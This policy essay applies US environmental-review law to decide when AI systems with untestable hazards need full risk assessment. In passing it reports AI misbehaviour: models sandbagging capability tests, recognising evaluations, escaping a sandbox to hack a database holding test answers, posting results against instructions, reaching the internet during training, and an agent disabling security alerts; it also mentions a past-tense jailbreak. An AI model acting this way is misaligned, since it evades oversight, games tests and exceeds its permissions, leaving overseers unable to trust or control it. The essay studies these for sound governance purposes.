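# When AI Systems with Untestable Hazards Need a Full Risk Assessment

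## Short findings, full assessments and hazards that cannot yet be tested

Many public bodies review proposals at two levels. The reviewer starts with screening, a limited look at what a proposal might do. If screening gives good grounds to expect no significant harm, the reviewer writes a short finding explaining why, and the review ends. Otherwise a full assessment follows, which is a detailed study of the possible harms, their likelihood, the alternatives and the safeguards. The trigger is the stated condition that moves a case from screening to a full assessment.

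Setting a trigger for a full assessment is fairly easy when someone can measure the harm, but often nobody can measure the harms advanced AI systems might cause. Several developers have conceded that their models might help a novice make a biological weapon, and some experts think that future systems could come to operate outside anyone's control. Such a hazard is untestable if the responsible body accepts it as possible but has no test that could confirm or exclude it. Someone must still decide whether the system gets a short finding or a full assessment.

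The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Reviewers of AI systems quite often find a hazard while knowing almost nothing about the risk, like a person who finds an unlabelled bottle in a shed.

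### Two levels of review in US environmental law

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1 January 1970, illustrates how the two levels fit together. It binds federal agencies, including when they fund or approve other people's projects. Congress wrote it partly with new technology in mind. The text lists "new and expanding technological advances" among the threats to the environment, as Wright (1985) pointed out in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*.

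The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires no environmental document for an action that is not final, one where preparing the document would clearly conflict with another law, or one where the agency has no authority to consider environmental factors. It also exempts any action within a categorical exclusion, defined as a category of actions that an agency has determined normally does not significantly affect the human environment. Excluded actions bypass both levels of review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). Because an exclusion relies on what an agency already knows about a class of actions, it suits routine work but is of little use for the first action of its kind.

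Where no exclusion applies, the agency prepares an environmental assessment if it foresees no significant effect or if the significance of the effect is unknown. This concise public document must give the basis for either a finding of no significant impact, which is the American name for the short finding, or a determination that the agency needs to write an environmental impact statement. The agency may use any reliable data source. It must do new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and delay are not unreasonable, so screening can lawfully end with some facts still missing.

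The environmental impact statement is the full assessment. An agency must issue one when a proposal has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the quality of the human environment. Under the original list of contents, which Congress revised in 2023, the statement covered:

- the environmental impact of the proposal;
- the adverse effects that nobody could avoid if it went ahead;
- the alternatives to it;
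- the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

A short finding defends a single conclusion. The statement has to lay out a choice, including the option of doing something else.

The 1970 Act required only the detailed statement, and the assessment came later. Wright, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that it was needed because the law would be ineffective if an agency could avoid the statement just by announcing that its project would do no significant harm. The Council on Environmental Quality, which the Act created, therefore issued regulations requiring agencies to support any finding of no significant harm with evidence and analysis. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) has since removed all of its regulations under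 the Act, and agencies now work mainly from their own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Agencies must still write assessments because Congress added that duty to the statute in 2023.

The case before Wright's court concerned a hazard that nobody could then measure. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved an experiment in which two University of California scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, would apply genetically altered bacteria to potatoes, tomatoes and beans to protect the crops from frost. It would have been the first NIH-approved release of engineered organisms into the open environment. NIH had named the spread of such organisms as a potential hazard in a 1976 impact statement. Yet its review record covered the spread of these bacteria in one sentence, which said that wind or insects might carry some of them away, but that few living cells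 would travel and natural processes would limit their survival.

The court found this wholly inadequate. NIH had addressed how many bacteria might escape but not what they might do afterward. The director's statement that the experiment posed "no significant risk" did not make up for the omission, because it was not based on any analysis of the spread. The judges kept the experiment on hold until NIH completed a proper assessment. They did not order an impact statement, and left open whether the experiment needed one. A House subcommittee had described such releases as "low probability, high consequence risk", which is a reasonable description but assumes that somebody knows the probability.

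None of this determines what an agency must decide. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) calls the Act purely procedural and says it requires a report on a proposal's consequences and feasible alternatives. Wright gave the Act two purposes, to make federal agencies consider environmental effects and to let the public examine how they did so. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the Supreme Court in *Seven County*, called it "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", according to E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*. The Court ruled 8–0 on 29 May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, it held that the appeals court in Washington had failed to give an agency the substantial deference that such cases require. The same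 appeals court ruled against NIH, so courts might review an agency's decision less closely today than they reviewed NIH's.

### Assessing, safeguarding and stopping

Deciding whether to assess a risky technology fully is separate from deciding whether to add safeguards or whether to stop, but people who argue about such technology often treat the three as one decision. By 1976, NIH had made all three separately for genetic engineering. It wrote a full impact statement, allowed certain laboratory experiments under carefully specified conditions, and banned five categories of experiment, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms. Two years later, it gave its director power to waive the ban.

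The review of the California experiment blurred the same decisions. When NIH's advisory committee first considered the application, in October 1982, members asked about the number of sites, the lack of adequate information and possible effects on rainfall. They voted in favour by only 7–5, with two abstentions. The applicants then modified the proposal, including by cutting the number of sites from six to one, and the committee approved it 19–0. Fewer sites may well have meant less exposure, and the workers were to wear respirators to avoid inhaling the bacteria. But these safeguards did not show what the bacteria would do if they spread, and the court later found that the review contained nothing of substance on that question.

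AI developers face a similar temptation. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Adding safeguards does not settle whether the hazard also deserved a fuller study.

Stopping a system, banning it permanently and ordering further study require different amounts of evidence. Stopping a useful system on bare suspicion sacrifices its benefits, and a permanent ban should rest on much more than ignorance. An order for further study commits the reviewer to much less, so it can reasonably rest on weaker grounds. The trigger for a full assessment should not simply copy a developer's capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or take other stated steps. By the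 time a model has demonstrably reached that level, the most useful time for a study may have passed.

However, an order to assess can work as a temporary stop. The injunction in the NIH case halted the California experiment, but the halt was to last only until NIH had done the assessment properly.

### Four reasons why an AI hazard may be untestable

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The gap has several causes, and a reviewer needs to know which applies because their remedies differ.

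No test exists for some hazards. One worry is that millions of people, by handing more and more decisions to AI systems, will gradually lose the skills needed to oversee those systems. Researchers can study one person's reliance on a chatbot, but according to Bengio and colleagues, they lack empirical methods to detect or measure the combined effect on a society, and the possibility remains highly speculative. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when nobody thought to look for a failure. For example, researchers found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense could get round a model's safety training.

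A test for a hazard may exist but be too easy. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, become "saturated" when many models score near the top. Leading models now approach or exceed expert scores on a range of benchmarks that resemble tasks relevant to biological and chemical weapons. If two models answer nearly every question on such a benchmark correctly, their scores would not show whether one is far more useful to a weapon-maker than the other.

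Other tests would be informative, but researchers cannot run them. The direct way to learn whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon is to give some novices the model, give others only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. Such a study could endanger people and could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore set harmless tasks that involve similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and must then justify applying the results to the dangerous task. The California experiment raised a related problem, since the most direct way to learn how engineered bacteria spread outdoors was to release some. In its 1976 statement, NIH had warned that ending an experiment would not stop the spread of a hazardous organism already in the environment.

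Finally, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Evaluators call this sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 model also produced working notes during evaluations that mentioned a possible test. These are laboratory results, and Bengio and colleagues caution that such behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Even so, a reviewer who has only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or was sandbagging.

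More work can fix some of these problems but not others. Evaluators can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, at least for a while, but weapons experiments remain unlawful however diligent the developer is. A poor score on an easy test is still reassuring if the model was doing its best, but a model that underperforms when observed can produce a reassuring score even on an excellent test. Even with a perfect test, there are statistical limits on what a finite number of trials can rule out.

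### Proof of harm and proof of safety

If a reviewer orders a full assessment only on proof that a system is dangerous, a system with an untestable hazard will pass screening because that proof will not arrive. The systems that people understand least will pass most easily. The rule also rewards developers for testing less. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. A developer who gives testers little time and access will therefore tend to have less evidence of danger to report. Developers also have a commercial reason to limit testing, since delaying a release to do more of it risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

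Suppose instead that the reviewer demands proof of safety before writing a short finding. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Applied strictly, the rule could therefore send every general-purpose system to a full assessment, including a modest update to a model that people have used for a year without trouble. Screening would no longer identify the few systems that deserve close study, and those systems would probably get less attention because the reviewer's limited staff would have so many others to assess. Developers would also have no reason to produce better evidence, because their systems would fail the rule anyway.

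The difficulty is well known in AI policy. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report, on which experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not resolve the dilemma.

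For the narrower decision about assessment, I think the dilemma is real but milder than that description suggests.

Ordering a full assessment too early wastes money and time, but it doesn't lock in a bad rule, because the assessment itself gathers evidence. A mistaken short finding can do far more harm if nobody can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or restrict it when new evidence appears, but once the company has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

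## When in development the question must be asked

Once a company has published a model's weights, a full assessment can do little except describe what may follow, but a reviewer who starts much earlier has no model to study. The D.C. Circuit faced this timing problem with a nuclear technology in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). Judge Wright wrote the opinion, as he later did in the case on the frost-preventing bacteria.

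### The breeder reactor and the crystal ball

The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, was developing a breeder reactor, which would make more fuel than it used. Ordinary reactors mainly split uranium-235, which is rare. In a breeder, fast neutrons leave the core, enter a blanket of the much more common uranium-238 and turn some of it into plutonium-239, which can also fuel reactors. In about ten years, a typical breeder would make enough plutonium to refuel itself and supply a second reactor of similar size.

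The Commission had built small experimental breeders in the 1950s. By 1968 it had a ten-volume plan for creating a breeder industry, and in 1971 President Nixon committed the country to a successful demonstration by 1980. Congress provided $130 million for fiscal 1972, and the Commission expected federal spending to eventually exceed $2 billion.

The Commission accepted that it had to write an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, but resisted writing one for the programme as a whole. Its lawyers called the programme remote and speculative, and said that a statement would force the agency "to look into the crystal ball" and would contain nothing meaningful. The trial judge ruled for the Commission because the programme was still at the research stage, but he was uneasy about where the line fell. He asked the lawyers when a statement became necessary between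 the discovery of E = mc², when nobody needed one, and the operation of a thousand breeder reactors, long before which one would surely be needed.

The appeals court reversed his decision. Wright reasoned that developing the breeder already affected the environment in practice, because utilities could not build the plants without that work and because the money spent on it would create pressure to use the result. Research budgets also determine which energy sources a country can choose from decades later.

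Wright rejected the objection that predicting a technology's effects is crystal-ball gazing. The Act requires agencies to predict effects before anyone fully knows them, so they have to do some forecasting. A statement about reactors in the year 2000 could be much rougher than one about traffic on a proposed highway, and part of its purpose was to identify the effects that remained essentially unknown. This is the most useful part of the opinion for an untestable hazard, because it means an agency should report what it doesn't know in an assessment and can't use that ignorance as a general excuse for never writing one.

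### Four questions about timing

Wright did accept that an assessment can come too early. When people know little about a technology and its use is doubtful and distant, a statement will consist of guesswork, and he did not want agencies modelling their work on Jules Verne. An assessment can also come too late. Once commercial success is certain, the agency can write a thorough and accurate statement, but by then it has spent the money and dropped the alternatives. To find a point in between, he asked four questions:

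- How likely is commercial success, and how near is it?
- How much meaningful information do people already have about the technology's effects, and about the alternatives?
- How far is development committing resources for good and closing off other options?
- How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

He then applied them to the breeder, mostly using the Commission's own papers. Commercial use looked likely and fairly near, even if ten years seems a long time. The president had set a date, Congress was funding the program, and the Commission already had a detailed schedule running to 1980. Its director of reactor development had written that careful work could produce a viable industry.

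The Commission also had plenty of information. The impact statement for the first demonstration plant contained estimates of the radioactive waste that one commercial plant would produce each year and the land needed to store it. Other studies forecast how many plants utilities would build by 2000, so the Commission could extrapolate to national totals for both. It had also prepared a cost-benefit analysis that extended beyond 2000 but left out environmental costs. Wright thought that if the Commission trusted its forecasts enough to use them when asking Congress for money, it could make environmental forecasts of similar quality. The Commission had also told the court that government and private groups had studied the alternatives for years.

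Federal spending on the breeder was already closing off other options. It exceeded $100 million a year, and the Commission admitted that it had slowed work on other technologies, including rival breeder designs. The possible harm was also serious. The Commission expected that by 2000 there would be some 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated high-level waste, which would remain hazardous for hundreds of years.

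All four answers favoured an immediate statement, so the case is little help when the answers conflict, as they usually will for an untestable AI hazard. The possible harm is severe and the developer is spending heavily, which are reasons to start, but information is scarce, which is a reason to wait. Severity is also harder to use than it was for nuclear waste, because everyone agreed that the waste would exist. A reviewer of an AI system may have to say how bad a harm would be if the technology succeeds and the hazard turns out to be real.

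The court left the initial decision with the agency, which had the expertise, but advised agencies running long research programmes to check regularly, perhaps every year, whether the time for a statement has come. It also advised them to state their reasons whenever they decide to wait. Stating reasons helps ensure that officials have considered the question properly, and it gives a court something to examine. The Commission had no procedure for such checks and had given no reasons of its own. Its lawyers' explanations were inconsistent and might not have been the Commission's real reasons, so the judges turned to other material in the record, much of it the Commission's own reports.

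This advice has a drawback. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) suggested that agencies might find it easier to prepare a full statement than a refusal that would survive in court. If so, screening would save no work. A written reason for waiting should therefore be short and name the information the reviewer is waiting for.

### What became of the test and the breeder

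Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court stopped judges from using the four questions to order early statements. *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) concerned coal mining in the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of four states. Environmental groups wanted one impact statement for the whole region. The appeals court in Washington had used nearly the same test as in the breeder case. It thought the available information and the severity of the effects already favoured a statement. But it was unsure whether officials would ever produce a regional plan, and it believed they were avoiding irreversible commitments for now. It told them to report on their intentions once an environmental study of the region was published.

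Justice Lewis Powell, writing for seven justices, held that the Act sets the deadline. An agency must have its final statement ready when it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal for federal action. Before then, a court may not use its own balancing test to decide when the agency should prepare one. Powell feared that such a test would leave agencies unsure of their duties, draw judges into daily administration, invite lawsuits and produce many unnecessary statements. He also argued that, since nobody had proposed a plan for the region, nobody could predict how much coal activity there would be or what its consequences would be.

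Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) argued that the decision had undercut attempts to bring environmental factors deeper into policy-making. Still, the decision kept statements for whole programmes. Powell agreed that the government's new national coal-leasing programme needed one because it was a coherent plan with significant environmental consequences. He noted in a footnote that, under the Act, agencies should consider the environment while a proposal is taking shape, even though courts must wait. He objected to judges inventing a test that Congress had not written. An agency, a legislature or a company could still adopt the four questions for its own use.

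Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, defended the test in a partial dissent. Federal officials had said that a statement for the region would take more than three years to write, so they would need to start long before they proposed anything. Marshall argued that if courts can intervene only after the proposal, they can do little except halt a finished plan while the agency writes a justification for what it has already decided.

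An AI rule can meet both justices' concerns if it requires the question to be asked at events everyone can recognise, such as the approval of a large training run, and if the first of those events comes early enough for the answer to affect development. The four questions would then guide the decision at each event, and nobody would have to guess when a full assessment had become due.

The Commission issued a proposed final version of its programme statement in January 1975. Environmental Law Reporter's *A Look at the Present Status of the Breeder Reactor Program* (1975) reports that the statement was widely criticised for offering little more than assurances about the dangers of plutonium. Its economic section at least gave outsiders assumptions to check. The Environmental Protection Agency, the General Accounting Office and the Rand Corporation, a research institute, all concluded that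 the Commission had overstated the programme's likely benefits. Federal agencies acknowledged the statement's inadequacies but still wanted the research to continue.

By then the programme was in trouble. The estimated cost of development had risen from $3.9 billion in 1969 to $10.7 billion in 1974. The Commission had planned for 400 commercial breeders by 2000, but its successor agency now expected between zero and 80. In 1983 Congress ended funding for the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee.

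Wright concluded that commercial use was near because the Commission was confident of it, and the Commission was wrong. The order was still reasonable, since the public has good reason to examine the alternatives to a technology that may fail. But reviewers should be careful with a developer's forecasts of its own success. A developer that is raising money has reason to make success sound close, and may call the same technology speculative when asked about its harms.

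### The four questions before and during training

The Act does not bind a private company that trains a model without federal money or approval, so most AI developers can use Wright's questions only as a guide. He asked about commercial success because a reactor would have its main effects once utilities built it in large numbers, but that question needs changing first for AI, since a model can do harm before anyone sells it.

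In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described two failures involving unreleased models. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the test's answers. Another model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such failures to an aircraft on a test flight crashing into people on the ground. A reviewer should therefore ask how soon a model could affect anyone outside the development team, whether or not it is for sale.

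Before training, developers cannot test a model because it does not exist yet. It may still be likely to enter use soon, since a company that commits a great deal of computing power to a training run presumably expects to use the result. Earlier models provide some evidence, and developers can gather more from small experiments. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company first ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

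Small training runs provide weaker evidence than the Commission had. The Commission could estimate total waste by multiplying the waste from one plant by the expected number of plants. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for whether a larger model will deceive its users. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges this difficulty, referring to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

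The main reason to start before training is that the developer can still train a smaller model, change the method, secure the training environment or wait for better tests. Although an assessment written at this point will predict the model's behavior poorly, it can cover these alternatives fairly well. The developer can also record which results would justify stopping the run, before anyone has an interest in explaining those results away.

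Developers begin to learn about the actual model during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how the company tracks signs of misalignment, or behaviour that developers did not intend, during reinforcement learning. Staff use these signs when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. The evidence is incomplete because monitors can miss misbehaviour and a model in training has been run only on the tasks its trainers gave it.

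Harm can also begin during training. In September 2026, an OpenAI system being trained in an environment meant to have no internet connection reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and resumed in October, planning to keep them off the internet until it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

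A developer can stop a training run after starting it, but the money spent on computing is gone, and a company that has nearly finished an expensive run has a strong reason to complete it. OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system is safe enough.

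### The four questions before internal use and before release

By the time a company considers using a model internally, testers can examine it directly, but they still know little about how it behaves over long stretches of real work because it hasn't done any yet. Internal use also increases the possible harm. IT之家 explains that OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to company code, messages and infrastructure, and wider access to the internet.

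Internal use can also limit a developer's later options, though less obviously. Transformer noted Anthropic's report that Claude models write more than 80% of the company's internal code, and raised the possibility that a capable model could quietly distort the research behind its successors. Nobody has shown that a model has done this on a serious scale. If one did, withdrawing it would not repair the later systems, and the developer might not know which results to distrust. Staff may also come to depend on a model they use every day.

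If a system has a severe hazard that can't be tested, the company should decide whether to do a full assessment by the start of internal use, and preferably before training. Waiting until release would provide more information, but much of it would come from exposing the company, and perhaps outsiders, to the hazard.

The reviewer has the most evidence just before release. Internal use reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI also urges caution about such evidence because its researchers' tasks differ from other people's, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block bad actions make it harder to learn what a model would have done without them.

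Pre-release tests do not necessarily become more informative as models improve. In a system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's research found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A reviewer still has to find out whether the tests overstate or understate a model's safety.

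By this stage the developer has paid for the training and used the model, so an assessment that begins now is much like the late statement that Wright warned about. It can still affect the release, because a company can hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or offer it to a few customers first. Publishing the weights deserves separate attention even if the model has passed every earlier review, because nobody can undo publication.

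A full assessment that took three years, as the coal region study did, would describe models that companies had long since replaced. The 1973 commentary in Environmental Law Reporter drew a "tiered" approach from Wright's opinion, with a broad statement early in a programme and narrower ones for later projects. Wright also expected agencies to amend their statements as they learned more. A reviewer could similarly assess a family of models once, before the first large training run, and amend that assessment as each model reaches internal use or release. A modest update would then need a few pages, but the reviewer would reopen the whole study for a model with a new kind of ability.

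### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a comparable sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the main protection is containment. Internal deployment adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment.

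This partly corrects an older approach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reached the "High" capability threshold, but required safeguards during development only for one that reached "Critical". A developer following that rule has to recognise a capability before the stricter duties begin, which is difficult when the tests are poor. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework and building in safeguards earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Other companies' policies also schedule checks by stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples.

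OpenAI's stages are as clear as Powell wanted, because everyone can tell when a model moves into internal use. But a review on leaving the research stage comes too late, after much of the training, and the September escape happened during training. The documentation OpenAI proposed for continuing a run would cover part of this gap, though a decision to start a run needs its own review.

The reviews also have a narrower purpose than the statement Wright ordered. They determine whether a model may advance, which is mainly a decision about safeguards. Wright wanted Congress and the public to be able to read a study of the effects and the alternatives. He quoted a commentator's complaint that small groups of experts with a stake in a technology were deciding which risks the public should bear.

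In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

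Wright's advice about written reasons would be useful here and would take little work. At each review, OpenAI could record why it had let a model advance without a fuller study and what it still did not know. The assessors could then compare that record with the model's later behaviour. The judges in 1973 had no such record, so they had to work out from the Commission's other papers whether it was right to wait.

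## Whether a hazard is credible enough to count

When a review is requested at the right time, the reviewer still has to decide which hazards to include. People can imagine many ways an AI system might cause a disaster, so the reviewer needs a way to recognise a credible hazard without measuring it.

American courts have had to decide whether hazards from engineered bacteria and from terrorist attacks on nuclear plants were credible enough to count. Some of their reasoning applies to AI better than the rest.

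### NIH's own warning about escaped bacteria

The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the case on the frost-preventing bacteria, centered on a hazard that NIH itself had described in its 1976 impact statement, in which an engineered organism escapes, finds a suitable ecological niche, multiplies and spreads. NIH was then considering escapes from permitted experiments. When it later reviewed the deliberate release of the bacteria, its only sentence on dispersal came almost word for word from the applicants' proposal.

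Nobody had measured how likely the bacteria were to disrupt an ecosystem, and Judge Wright didn't ask for a number. He reasoned that the experiment clearly raised the possibility that NIH had warned of in 1976, and that this weighed heavily in favour of a full impact statement. The warning didn't prove that the hazard was real, but to avoid a full statement, NIH would have to show that this particular experiment did not carry the danger, or that it had changed its view of the danger for good reasons.

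Calling the effects "currently unknown" was not an explanation. Under the regulations at the time, high uncertainty about effects was itself a reason to consider a full statement. If that answer had been accepted, an agency could have dismissed any danger it had named by never studying it.

The university's better argument was that bacteria with the same frost-preventing trait already existed in nature, and that chemically mutated versions had been used without environmental trouble. But the applicants had told NIH that their engineered bacteria would be more stable and competitive than the chemical mutants, and the university conceded at the hearing that they were probably more stable and competitive than the natural strains too. The qualities that made the product worth developing also made it more likely to survive and spread. A developer who points to the safe record of an earlier AI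 model makes much the same argument, so the reviewer should check whether the developer also advertises the new model as better in ways that would make the hazard worse.

Expert approval didn't settle the matter either. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Senior Judge MacKinnon said he could understand the advisory committee's final 19–0 vote to approve, because the organisms were much like those already living in the fields and subject to the same natural controls. He thought an assessment would mainly reassure lay people, who are "easily frightened" by new science. He also complained that the objectors had sent NIH no comments when it asked for them, and feared that delays from lawsuits could cripple genetic engineering.

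The scientists may well have known more than they wrote down, but their minutes gave no reason to expect that any escaped bacteria would be harmless. A House subcommittee had also doubted that the scientists' committee had the expertise to judge environmental hazards. A reviewer of an AI system should likewise look for the experts' reasons, and check that they know the relevant field, before counting their votes.

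The D.C. Circuit did not treat a credible hazard in one experiment as grounds for restricting the whole technology. It lifted the part of the trial court's injunction that barred NIH from approving any other deliberate release, because that part was too broad. It did not require an impact statement for the 1978 change that let the director waive the ban, because the change committed NIH to nothing. It also did not require one for deliberate releases as a group, though it told NIH to consider properly whether to prepare one. An AI reviewer similarly needs some link between the hazard and the system under review. For instance, the fear that a model might copy itself to other computers is no reason to study a small model that can't complete a task of more than a few steps.

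### Terrorism at nuclear plants

Unlike the spread of bacteria, a terrorist attack depends on people's plans, which may be secret. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, had to consider such attacks in its environmental reviews.

The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) concerned a planned spent-fuel storage facility at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC had written a 26-page assessment and a finding of no significant impact without analysing the effects of an attack. It argued that an attack was too far removed from the expected results of granting a licence, and that any analysis would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk. It also argued that the law no longer required worst-case analysis and that a public process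 was the wrong place for security secrets.

The judges rejected all of this. They held that an agency can study the likely methods and weapons, the weak points of the building and the radiation that different kinds of damage might release without knowing the probability of an attack. NRC had been doing work of this kind for decades. Since 1977 it had required plants to plan against a "design basis threat", a description of a hypothetical attack, including the number of attackers, their training and their weapons. Its 1983 draft policy on severe accidents recommended modelling and expert judgement where data were scarce, and gave sabotage as an example. The probability of an AI hazard may be just as hard to estimate, but people can often describe how the harm would unfold in enough detail to study it.

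The Ninth Circuit still let agencies ignore hazards that were "remote and highly speculative". In 1988 it had decided that the Air Force didn't need to study nuclear war before building an emergency communications network, although opponents said the network would make war more likely and would be a target. The opponents at Diablo Canyon also argued that a new facility would attract an attack, so the two cases aren't sharply distinct. One difference was that the government was now spending heavily to prevent the kind of attack that the NRC called speculative. Another was that the NRC had dismissed the possibility as a matter of law, without answering the opponents' factual claims.

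On worst cases, the judges noted that the opponents had asked only for the range of likely effects if an attack succeeded. Under a 1986 federal rule, an impact statement had to cover even unlikely catastrophes if the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on "pure conjecture". That rule and the Council on Environmental Quality's other regulations are no longer in force, but it still sensibly describes the distinction a reviewer is trying to draw between credible hazards and conjecture.

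Three years later, the Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). New Jersey wanted NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing its licence for 20 years. The judges held that the renewal was not a close enough cause of the harm, because someone would have to commit the crime, the agencies responsible for preventing it would have to fail, and NRC had no authority over the airspace.

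The judges were following two Supreme Court decisions, from which they concluded that an agency's responsibility under the Act ends roughly where its control does. In one, NRC did not have to study the distress that residents might feel when a reactor at Three Mile Island restarted. In the other, a truck-safety agency did not have to study increased traffic from Mexican trucks that it had no power to keep out. The judges also ruled against New Jersey for the separate reason that NRC had already considered sabotage in a general impact statement on licence renewals. NRC accepted that it could not accurately quantify the threat, but called the risk small and expected the damage to be no worse than from a severe accident that began inside the plant.

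*NEPA and terrorism* (2009), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, called the ruling on causation troubling and objected that the judges had not considered the Act's purpose.

The two courts were closer on measurement than their results suggest. The Third Circuit agreed that an agency can't escape its duties merely by asserting that a risk is unquantifiable, but it expected the challenger to show that a more meaningful analysis was possible, which New Jersey had not done. The Ninth Circuit expected NRC to show that it could not analyse the risk, and thought NRC's security reviews suggested that it could. The Ninth Circuit's approach is more practical for AI, because an outsider who objects to a system usually can't examine it. The developer has the model, the test results and the staff who know what further work might reveal.

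The courts also disagreed about what precautions prove. The Ninth Circuit could not reconcile NRC's "top to bottom" security review with its claim that attacks were too remote to consider. The Third Circuit replied that guarding against a danger doesn't by itself create a duty to assess it. That view makes practical sense because a developer would install fewer safeguards if each one counted as an admission. The reviewer can avoid this problem by looking at why the developer took the precaution. Routine filters are weak evidence of a credible hazard, but a company that adds filters because its tests could not rule out dangerous help to weapon-makers has acknowledged the hazard, much as NIH did in 1976.

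The Third Circuit's rule on causation would exclude most misuse if it were applied directly to AI policy, because a person who builds a weapon with a model's help is also a criminal acting independently. But the judges were mainly concerned with control, and an AI developer decides what the model learns, which requests it should refuse, who can use it and whether to publish the weights. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a study could change any decision the developer or regulator can make. If it could, the reviewer should not leave the hazard out just because a criminal is involved.

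Including a hazard need not lead to a full assessment. The Ninth Circuit sent the Diablo Canyon case back without saying what NRC should conclude. NRC wrote a supplement to its short assessment, and the court rejected a challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the same court held that the Navy had to address a possible attack on its site in downtown San Diego and found that it had done so adequately.

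### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

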